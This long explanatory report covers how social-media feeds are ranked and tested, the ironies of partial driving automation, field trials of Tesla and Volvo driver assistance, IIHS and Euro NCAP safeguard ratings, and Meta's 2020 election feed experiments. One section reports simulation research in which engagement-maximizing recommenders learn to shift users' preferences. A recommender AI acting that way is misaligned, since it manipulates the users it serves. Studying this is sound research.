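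"Not interested" buttons are the most direct way for users to influence what a feed shows them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that Twitter's 2023 ranking formula gave negative feedback a high weight, so a user could improve the feed by taking some time to reject posts. The institute would have preferred more explicit controls. Few people are likely to make that effort, and those who do may not be typical users.

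Some companies survey users about what they thought of a post. X's code reserves the twelfth slot in the feed for a survey when there is one. No company can ask about every post, so it has to estimate everyone else's opinions from a small number of answers. YouTube said in 2021 that it asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and trains a model to predict the ratings other viewers would give.

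The system can then add the predicted answer to the ranking score as another weighted term. In the example of Posts A and B with a reply weight of 10, suppose users would call Post A worth their time with probability 0.50 and Post B with probability 0.20. If the answer has a weight of 0.5, Post A's score rises to 0.35 and Post B's to 0.34, so the photo ranks just above the argument. With a weight of 0.4, the argument would stay ahead. Even with a survey, somebody still has to make the policy choice of how much the answer counts relative to a click.

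Quality ratings are based on the post itself rather than on user reactions such as clicks. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. One of their rankings moved posts up if software rated them high on qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, and another also moved insults and moral outrage down. Such ratings depend on a classifier and on whoever decided what it should look for.

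### How companies choose between versions

A company can use an A/B test, a randomized experiment on its own users, to decide whether a reply should have a weight of 5 or 10. X's 2025 code allows for such tests because its settings can differ between experiment groups, and several unfinished features are labeled with the names of experiments. The 2026 code can also sort every pairing of a post and a viewer into one of 100 fixed groups and withhold some of them, which would let X measure what those posts contribute. The setting for withholding groups is zero by default.

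Large platforms can detect very small effects this way. Suppose a platform compares two groups of a million users each, and the time users spend on the app has a standard deviation of 30 minutes a day. The standard error of the difference between the groups' averages, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance, is 30 × √(2 ÷ 1,000,000), or about 0.04 minutes (2.5 seconds). A difference of five seconds a day, about twice the standard error, would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

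The company still has to choose what to measure, and the results can differ between apps. Stray and colleagues ran such a test from outside the companies, using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Combined, their five alternative rankings slightly reduced hostility between parties. They cut active use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X. A manager who cared only about time spent would reject these rankings at Facebook but might well adopt them at X.

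Short or small tests can also mislead. Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users take about three months to adjust to a change, so a two-week test may mostly measure their reaction to its novelty. When only 1% of users have a new ranking, the people who write posts have little reason to adapt to it. If everyone had it, they might start writing the kinds of posts it ranks highly. The researchers therefore expect their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for all users.

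### How reactions become training data

The platform records what each user did with the posts it showed and uses those records to train the next version of the model. A user who lingers on three videos of car crashes may get more of them, which creates more chances to linger. The records are also far from complete, because the platform can't observe how anyone would have reacted to a post it didn't show.

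Even for posts that people saw, the records don't separate how appealing a post was from where the software put it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) separated the two in an experiment with 585 American Reddit users. Each participant looked at screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, ten posts at a time, and picked one to three they wanted to read more about. The researchers rotated the order, so the same post appeared at the top for some people and near the bottom for others.

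In one experiment, moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that people would pick it by about 40%. If 30% of people would choose a post at the top, about 20% would choose it lower down. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices, and a higher position did not make posts seem more relevant, trustworthy or well made, so position seems to affect attention rather than judgement. The experiment used still images and made everyone choose something. On a real feed, where people can stop scrolling at any point, a low position could be a bigger disadvantage.

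A post's position affects how many clicks it gets, which can mislead a model trained on clicks. If two equally appealing posts appear in first and eighth place, the first might get 30 clicks from 100 people and the other 20. A model that trains on the raw clicks will rate the first post as 50% more appealing, and may put similar posts at the top next time. Engineers can reduce this error by including each post's position in the training data, or by shuffling a few posts at random to measure the effect of position alone.

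Feed-ranking systems can also reserve some space for posts with no track record yet. X's August code could lift one post into roughly the fifteenth or sixteenth slot if it had fewer than 1,000 views and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. This gives the model some evidence about these posts, though fewer people are likely to look that far down the feed.

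## What theory predicts about supervision and engagement

Partial automation relies on the driver to catch its mistakes, and feed ranking relies on users' behaviour to reveal what they value. Researchers have theoretical reasons to doubt both assumptions. Drivers may become less watchful as the car becomes more reliable, and a feed that holds people's attention for longer may leave them worse off.

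### The ironies of automation

The argument about supervision is older than driver assistance. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. Automation makes people worse at both. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

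Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over is difficult because skills fade without practice and because something has usually already gone wrong. Operators also need time to understand the situation. In manually controlled plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while a driver may have a few seconds. Bainbridge thought that failures that leave so little time needed a reliable automatic response.

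Drivers have some advantages over the operators Bainbridge described. They can see traffic ahead through the windshield, and most of them still drive manually fairly often. But Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and BlueCruise drivers need only an ordinary licence.

Later research distinguishes two reasons why people miss failures. As *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* explains, vigilance declines the longer someone monitors a system, while complacency comes from trusting a reliable system too much. A short trip limits the decline in vigilance, but complacency could build up over months of trouble-free trips.

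In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, forty people spent four half-hour sessions on a computer flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while automation looked for system malfunctions. The automation caught either a constant share of the malfunctions or a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes. People were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed when that share was constant. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites another experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the whole job by hand.

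The engineer Phil Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, applies this to a car that stops at stop signs. If the car stopped at only half of them, the driver would be ready to brake at every one, but hardly anybody will be ready when a car that has stopped at 999 in a row drives through the thousandth.

### Why a more reliable car could crash more

Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its supervisor as one combined system. A simple version of their approach is:

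crash rate = system failures per mile × chance that the driver misses a failure

A "failure" here is an error that will cause a crash unless the driver steps in. The numbers below are invented.

| | Miles per failure | Failures the driver misses | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reliable system | 1,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| More reliable system | 10,000 | 20% | 50,000 |
| More reliable system with good driver monitoring | 10,000 | 5% | 200,000 |
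| Extremely reliable system | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

In the second row, the system fails a tenth as often as in the first, but the car crashes twice as often because the driver is 20 times as likely to miss each failure.

Complacency produces this result only if the chance of missing a failure grows faster than the failures decline, and the experiments above show only that it grows. Other laboratory work suggests that better automation usually improves overall performance. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people with highly reliable decision aids are faster and more accurate than people with less reliable ones, and aids below about 70–75% reliability may be worse than no aid. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* also found that performance rose and fell with the automation's reliability, even though people's trust did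 not.

Those results may not carry over to cars, because the aids tested are wrong so often. In 100 decisions, an aid that is right 70% of the time makes 30 errors, and one that is right 90% of the time makes 10. People who miss 20% of the first aid's errors miss six. They would have to miss 60% of the second aid's errors to miss as many. People who see an error in every ten decisions are unlikely to become that complacent, but a driver who sees one in 10,000 miles might.

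The prediction also would not hold if failures were very rare, because a driver can miss at most all of them. Once the system fails less than once in 100,000 miles, it is safer than the one in the first row even if the driver is asleep. The danger in this example lies between 1,000 and 100,000 miles per failure, where the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still needs supervision.

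Driver monitoring might keep drivers attentive in that range. In the table, cutting missed failures from 20% to 5% lowers the crash rate from twice the original to half of it. But a gaze camera only measures where drivers look, and Bainbridge's log-keepers looked straight at numbers without noticing them. Koopman argues that monitoring has to become "attention management", which actively helps drivers stay alert and stops them from using the automation if they don't.

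The type of failure matters too. Drivers can cope with a clear limitation, such as a system that never stops for traffic lights, but Koopman considers a car that stops at nearly all of them arguably more dangerous. Over-the-air updates could make this worse by changing where the car fails, so that drivers watch for old mistakes and miss new ones. Carmakers can't sensibly fix complacency by adding failures on purpose. Bainbridge warned that operators would then stop trusting the system.

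The formula also leaves out the crashes that automation prevents. A car whose own failures cause some crashes could still crash less overall if it avoided enough of the driver's ordinary mistakes. Emergency braking might catch some failures that the driver misses. Researchers still treat complacency as an open problem, and *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tests drivers with failures that come without warning.

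### When longer sessions leave users worse off

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could refill it, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, it would look just as empty, but refilling it would be fine.

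In their model, two selves share control of each user. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. The reflective self compares the whole visit with other ways to spend the time, and the researchers treat its preferences as what the user really wants. After each post, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise, the reflective self can end the visit.

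A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, each post is worth *v* on average and costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each post, this interest continues with probability *q*, so the phase lasts an average of 1/(1 − *q*) posts. The user then keeps scrolling on impulse for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, which cost *W* each and give nothing back. The totals are:

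average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *v* is 2.5 and *W* is 1, and the platform tries two changes to its feed:

| | *q* | *p* | Posts per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Posts that are harder to stop scrolling | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

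Both changes double the length of a visit, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by two-thirds. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish between them.

As the platform raises *p*, engagement rises until the user quits. Visits lengthen until they reach ten posts, when *p* is about 0.86 and the net benefit is zero. If *p* goes any higher, the reflective self decides not to visit at all.

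Some impulsive appeal can be good for users. Suppose posts that make it harder to stop scrolling are also more enjoyable, so that *v* = 2.5 + *p*. The net benefit then peaks at 7, when *p* is 0.5, but session length keeps growing until *p* is about 0.91, where the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to user benefit only until *p* reaches 0.5.

The platform in the model goes wrong even though it is trying to make its users happy, because it assumes that people choose what they want. An outsider who built a browser extension to improve the feed would make the same mistake if the extension relied on the same behaviour to judge what users want.

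The model's weakest assumption may be that users can predict how good a visit will be and stay away if it won't be worth it. Under this assumption, a feed can waste all of its benefit but can't make people worse off on average than if they had never opened it. If people also open the app on impulse, the harm could be larger and they might never suddenly quit. Real platforms, however, know more than the length of a session, since they can see whether users come back and ask them what a post was worth. The reflective self also may not always be right, since someone can regret an evening of silly videos that they thoroughly enjoyed.

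### When the feed changes what users want

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that each user's preferences stay fixed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when recommendations change those preferences.

Suppose a user likes football and pottery equally, and the platform has a hundred times as many football videos. Showing extra football may slightly reduce engagement this week, but a user who becomes a devoted football fan will be easy to please for years. If engineers use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long period, training favours this strategy even if nobody intends it. Training doesn't favour it for a short-sighted recommender, which picks whatever the user is most likely to enjoy now, though such a recommender can still change preferences by accident.

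The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those preferences. They then scored the posts that users chose against three sets of preferences: those the users held at the time, those they started with, and the "natural" ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

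| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its users ended up choosing posts that were worth nothing by their original standards. The penalty largely fixed this, but it reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the unpenalized version. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though a manager who saw it in an A/B test might well call it a disaster.

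They also trained a model on past choices to predict, before launch, how a new recommender would shift preferences. The model ranked the long-term recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalized one, predicting a total score of 8.91 when the true score was 6.33.

The simulation can't show that real feeds do this. The researchers say they chose a setup in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. Moving away from one's starting preferences also isn't always bad, as when someone discovers chess through a feed and comes to love it.

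### When the most active users set the order

A feed might also promote extreme material because the people who react most have more extreme views than everyone else. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) combines a model of this process with two experiments on Americans recruited online.

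In the first experiment, 432 people each saw four lists of ten news articles in random order. Each list covered one event in a contested area (gender policies, vaccination, immigration or climate change), with articles from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants clicked on one article per list and reported whether they would like or share it.

Moving an article up one place made people about 9% more likely to click on it, so an article at the top was slightly more than twice as likely to be clicked as one at the bottom. People preferred articles that matched their own views. About 50% of strongly left-wing and 47% of strongly right-wing participants said they would like or share what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of the others.

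The researchers put these measurements into a simulation, then tested its predictions in a second experiment with 1,534 people. This time, each person's choices changed the ranking that later participants saw. Under the neutral ranking, every click counted as one point and everyone shared one list. Under the other ranking, a like or share added 100 points, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants each had a list based only on their own group's choices. The researchers ran each ranking three times for each of four topics, for a total of 24 runs of about 250 choices each.

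With the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more, and on centrist articles roughly 15–20% less. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. The lists changed a lot. For example, extreme-right articles moved from an average position of 7.7 in the neutral ranking to 3.2 in the list for right-leaning participants.

The study recorded real people's choices, which makes it stronger evidence than a simulation alone. But the experiment made both changes at once, so it can't separate their effects. Only the simulation varied them independently, and there personalization had the larger effect. The experiment also had only three runs per topic and ranking, too few for a significant result when the researchers treated each run as a single observation, although the results were significant when they grouped clicks into blocks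 of 10 to 50.

The size of the effect is specific to this setup. A like or share made a click count 101 times as much, everyone had to click on something, and all the articles were about divisive politics. The ranking also added up other people's reactions, whereas X's score depends on predictions about the individual viewer. D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest that the effect could be stronger on real platforms, where users can react in more ways, but leave the question open. They measured what people clicked on and did not test whether it changed their opinions or their affective polarization.

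### From a possible mechanism to its size

A model can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not that it explains what happens on real roads or feeds, because different causes can produce the same pattern. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews models of how opinions spread and describes several routes to polarization. In some, people move away from those they disagree with. In others, they interpret evidence to fit what they already believe. Only some of the models involve an algorithm, so reproducing polarization in a simulation doesn't establish that feeds caused it in a real society.

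Predicting the size of an effect requires measurements. In the driving example, the more reliable car halves the crash rate if drivers miss 5% of failures but doubles it if they miss 20%. That share is hard to measure on the road because failures are rare. If a car fails once in 10,000 miles, researchers would need about a million miles of driving to observe 100 failures. They can stage failures in a simulator instead, but a volunteer who sees three in an hour has had little chance to become as complacent as a driver who hasn't seen one for a year.

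## Experiments with drivers and tests of their cars

The most detailed evidence on drivers' attention comes from field trials, in which volunteers drive cars fitted with cameras in ordinary traffic. The recordings show where drivers look, what they do with their hands and how they respond to warnings. Simulators and test tracks add some evidence on how people react to hazards.

### What staged hazards and simulators add

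Drivers who are looking at the road may still fail to act. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance* cites studies from 2018 and 2022 in which people who trusted the automation too much failed to intervene even when they could see the hazard.

Automating steering may reduce drivers' attention more than automating speed. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) cites two early simulator studies in which attention deteriorated more with automated steering than with adaptive cruise control alone.

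Some results are more favourable. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) describes a field study in which Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than off, in similar conditions. This may be because Super Cruise keeps a safer distance, or because drivers switch it off when traffic starts to look difficult.

### Learning the timing of Tesla's reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. The cars had Autopilot, Tesla's more basic partial automation system, which at the time checked on drivers only by measuring turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a silent message and a flashing blue light. If the driver didn't respond,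 it added sounds, and finally it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. Of these reminders, 98% ended at the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that ended at the silent stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
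| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Share of reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The researchers conclude that drivers learned how long they could ignore the wheel before anything unpleasant happened, and switched from long lapses to shorter, more frequent ones. The last row of the table supports this. In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who were touching the wheel but not turning it enough for the sensor. By the fourth week, most went to drivers with both hands off. On a rough calculation, reminders to drivers with both hands off rose from about 50 to about 190 per 1,000 miles, a much bigger increase than the 26% rise in silent reminders.

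Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took an average of 2.6 seconds to put one back, and this barely changed over the month. A car at 70 mph covers about 81 metres in that time. Drivers might react faster to brake lights than to a silent message, so this doesn't measure how quickly they could take over in an emergency. But after a reminder ended, they let go again about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

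The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because Autopilot showed them on the center screen. Drivers looked towards the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder, but only 56% of the time during it.

One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and tried to turn Autopilot back on after three of them. The drop in lockouts therefore mostly reflects one person's behavior. It's also hard to say how common such drivers are. If the 14 volunteers were a random sample, finding one would be consistent with a share anywhere from under 1% to about a third of all drivers.

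The researchers analysed video only from around the reminders, so they can't say how distracted people were over whole trips. They see some hope in the results, because drivers clearly adapt to whatever the system requires, and a system that required real attention might get more of it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) makes the same point about training people to nudge a wheel.

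### Eating and phone use in a Volvo

In a second IIHS–MIT trial, Reagan and colleagues compared assisted driving with ordinary driving, which the Tesla study had not done. Each of 29 people drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks and used its Pilot Assist system when they liked. Analysts watched the highway video and coded, second by second, whether the driver was eating, grooming, handling a phone, pressing buttons or doing something similar.

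Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B after an update that made the automated steering available more continuously, and group C after another that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent.

| | Time distracted, weeks 1–2: manual | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: manual | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist | Total hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
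|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

IIHS's news release says that all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but this was true only in the second fortnight. In the first, groups A and B were less distracted with the system on. Their change from less to more distracted is what complacency would produce.

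The figures for those two groups are based on very little driving, though. Group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% amounts to about nine minutes of distraction among ten people, which a few long episodes of eating could account for. Even so, Group B's was the only statistically significant difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving in those two weeks. Group C's difference was significant in the first two weeks.

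Group C provides far more data, but the researchers recruited its members under a different rule about highway mileage, and its training emphasized the benefits of Pilot Assist instead of its limits. The group also had the strictest warnings and was the most distracted. Because of these differences, nobody can tell from this study whether the new warnings helped.

The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, which makes cause and effect hard to tell apart. Someone who is about to eat may turn it on for that reason. In that case the automation might not be the reason they eat, though it could still make drivers more willing to eat at the wheel. An experiment could separate these possibilities by telling drivers at random which trips to use it on.

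The larger study only partly confirmed an earlier, more dramatic result. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reported that, after a month, Volvo drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. Those drivers were group A. In the larger study, group C also took both hands off more often with Pilot Assist, although for only about 2% of the time, and group B hardly did so at all.

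In *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, a 2026 Motor1 interview, IIHS's head of vehicle research, Jessica Jermakian, says that people are more likely to do other things while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering, and that IIHS sees no safety benefit from these systems.

### Does it help if drivers can steer too?

Some systems switch off their steering when the driver turns the wheel slightly, and others keep helping. IIHS calls the second design cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used one of four systems:

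| | Stays on when the driver steers within the lane | Stops steering when the driver steers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-free on some roads | Ford BlueCruise | GM Super Cruise |
| Hands on the wheel | Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | Tesla Autopilot |

Owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car made by the same company as their own. In one, the road was empty. In another, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line, and in a third the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. After each video, owners said whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put their hands on the wheel.

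On the empty road, owners of cooperative systems and other owners gave similar answers about driving hands-free. Owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely than other owners to expect to pass the steady trailer hands-free, and 48% less likely with the weaving trailer. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side, by 26% with the steady trailer and 29% with the weaving one. These are relative differences, so "48% less likely" could mean a drop from 50% of owners to 26%, or from 10% to about 5%.

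Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers learn not to touch the wheel if they have to reactivate the system every time they do. Two details support this. The difference in hand use appeared only when there was something to worry about, which makes it less likely that Ford and Nissan owners simply like holding the wheel more. And most owners of the other systems wrongly believed that theirs, too, stayed on when they touched the wheel, so the difference probably comes from habit rather than from their beliefs about their cars.

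But IIHS didn't assign anyone to a car. Each cell of the table above holds one company's system, and Ford owners may differ from Tesla owners in age, driving style or reasons for buying the car. The survey gives some sign of this, since even on the empty road, owners of cooperative systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side. They could have learned that habit from the car or had it before they bought it. The owners were also predicting their own behavior while looking at a screen. A carmaker could resolve much of this uncertainty by randomly giving otherwise identical cars one steering rule or the other and recording what drivers did.

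### How IIHS rates the safeguards

IIHS had already made cooperative steering a requirement in its partial automation ratings, which Mueller's research also shaped. The ratings cover safeguards against misuse and inattention, not how well the car drives. IIHS rated one of the first 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024).

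| Area | What IIHS requires | Systems that met it, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | The system detects a covered camera or face, eyes off the road, and hands that are not ready to steer | 0 |
| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 |
| Emergency procedures | The car starts slowing within 35 seconds and calls for help, and the driver can't restart the automation on that drive | 1 |
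| Lane changes | The driver starts or confirms each one | 12 |
| Restarting after a stop | The car doesn't move off by itself after two minutes, or if the driver is looking away | 7 |
| Cooperative steering | Lane centering stays on when the driver steers within the lane | 11 |
| Safety features | The automation requires a fastened seat belt, emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 |

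IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024) specifies simple test equipment. Engineers cover the camera with foil, drape cheesecloth from a baseball cap over the driver's face, and strap an ankle weight to the steering wheel. The driver holds a foam block the size of a phone. The engineers run nearly every test three times, on flat, straight roads in daylight and good weather.

A system rated poor overall can still do well in some categories. Ford's systems met all the requirements for reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, but BlueCruise was still rated poor. It fell short on emergency procedures and safety features, which fits the earlier finding that drivers of the 2022 Mach-E could use it with emergency braking disabled. GM's Super Cruise was the only system with a full set of emergency procedures, but it changed lanes without the driver's approval and stopped steering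 when the driver steered.

A system can also score well despite a weakness. BlueCruise warned promptly in the reminder test, but the driver in that test looks away and keeps looking away, so the test wouldn't reveal that a 0.2-second glance at the road could reset the system's timer.

IIHS appears not to have published a second round of safeguard ratings. Mueller's overview, which runs to December 2026, mentions only the 2024 launch, and IIHS listed no new safeguard ratings in its news from May to October 2026.

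It is also hard to show that the first round of ratings changed any cars. IIHS said at the time that some manufacturers were already updating their software, so at least some of that work began before the ratings came out. The two Tesla systems ran software from before a December 2023 recall, so their ratings were out of date when IIHS announced them.

IIHS has a better record with crash avoidance. Mueller says its ratings and a voluntary commitment by 20 carmakers made emergency braking nearly universal. She also reports that cars with better-rated front crash prevention have larger reductions in insurance claims. She cites no such link for the safeguard ratings, so the idea that a car with better safeguards will crash less is still an assumption, though a reasonable one.

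### Euro NCAP's grades

Euro NCAP has evaluated highway assistance since 2018, separately from its better-known star ratings. Unlike IIHS, it also gives credit for how well the system drives. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving gradings* describes two scores, which combine into a grade of Very Good, Good, Moderate or Entry.

Assistance Competence covers both the help the car gives and how well it keeps the driver involved. To assess the help, Euro NCAP tests speed assistance, cruise control and steering. To assess driver involvement, it looks at driver monitoring, how clearly the car shows whether the system is on, whether driver and car can share control, and what the manufacturer tells buyers. A system that steers very well but lets the driver's attention drift can fall to an Entry rating for being unbalanced. Safety Backup covers what happens when the system fails, the driver stops responding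 or a collision is imminent.

In the 2025 round, the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X were rated Very Good. The Macan scored 85% for Assistance Competence and 92% for Safety Backup, according to Sagathevan (2025). Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the Mazda CX-80 and Xpeng G9 were rated Good, and the Tesla Model S, Volvo EX30 and MG ZS Moderate. Tesla and Volvo had also done badly in IIHS tests, though with different models and older software.

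Euro NCAP keeps making its tests harder. According to RoadSafe, it extended its driver-monitoring requirements in 2024 and added tests of whether cars avoid motorcyclists. *Euro NCAP* (2026), by the European road-safety group ETSC, describes a broader overhaul of the star ratings from 2026, with more attention to distracted and impaired drivers. A system graded Moderate in 2025 may therefore be better than one given the same grade a few years earlier.

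### Volunteers, rare failures and changing software

The volunteers in both field trials knew that cameras were filming them, and they had more training than most buyers get. The Tesla drivers had half an hour of instruction in a parked car and an hour on the road. The filming and training should have made the volunteers more careful than ordinary owners, so ordinary owners could be more distracted than the trials suggest. But the volunteers were new to both the car and the automation, and some of what they did in the first weeks may have been fumbling with an unfamiliar screen. Mueller and colleagues couldn't tell whether behaviour had settled by week 4, and say that MIT is following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer.

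Neither trial covered enough miles to measure how often drivers miss a dangerous failure. If such failures happened once every 10,000 miles, the Tesla study would have included about one.

The software also kept changing. The Teslas in the study ran 12 versions of it, and Tesla has since made a cabin camera the main check on drivers who use FSD. The rates of reminders and lockouts therefore describe a design that Tesla has partly replaced. The finding that drivers learn the system's timing may carry over better than these rates, because a gaze camera has timing rules too. Drivers who could work out how often to nudge the wheel could probably also learn how often they need to look at the road.

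## Randomized experiments on feeds and political attitudes

Since 2020, researchers have randomly assigned tens of thousands of Americans to different feeds to see whether their political attitudes change. Most of these experiments measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, which was about the average in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings.

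### Three changes to Meta's feeds in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta worked with outside academics to change what consenting users saw for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). One hypothesis was that this would reduce polarization over political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

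Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the ranked feed. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the ranked-feed group spent 73% more time there each day than the average monthly user, while the chronological-feed group spent 37% more. The chronological feed also showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it showed them fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Guess and colleagues found no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge. Some of the changes in content may have cancelled out, since less incivility and more untrustworthy news could push attitudes in opposite directions.

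Another experiment removed most reshared posts from participants' Facebook feeds. Participants saw much less political news, clicked on less, and knew less about the news, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. Their polarization did not change significantly either.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied echo chambers. They used Meta's internal software to estimate the political leaning of users, friends, pages and groups. The median American user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed for a randomly chosen group. Those sources supplied 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Sources that leaned neither way filled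 more of the freed space than sources on the other side did.

The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization and belief in false claims. The experiment could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction, but not smaller ones.

The treatment was also weaker than it sounds. Politics made up about 7% of what the median user saw, and about 55% of that came from like-minded sources. On a rough calculation, cutting those sources by a third removes only a little over one political post from every hundred posts of any kind. The researchers couldn't easily have cut more, because a stronger setting would have left some people's feeds nearly empty.

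### The dispute over Meta's temporary ranking changes

Meta was both a partner in this research and its subject. Nyhan and colleagues report that the lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan, controlled the text, and received no payment, and that Meta could not block publication. Critics have focused more on the ranked feed used as the comparison.

In a 2024 letter to *Science* titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election in ways that reduced news from untrustworthy sources. If so, participants who kept the ranked feed did not see Facebook's usual ranking.

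Randomization still makes the comparison fair for those months, but it can't show how a chronological feed compares with the ranking Meta uses at other times. Suppose the usual ranking widened the thermometer gap by 2 degrees and the temporary changes removed 1.5. The remaining half a degree would probably have been too small for the experiment to detect. Nobody has shown that this happened, since the letter was about untrustworthy news, not attitudes. The dispute bears more directly on the finding that chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy posts, because part of that difference may have come from the temporary measures.

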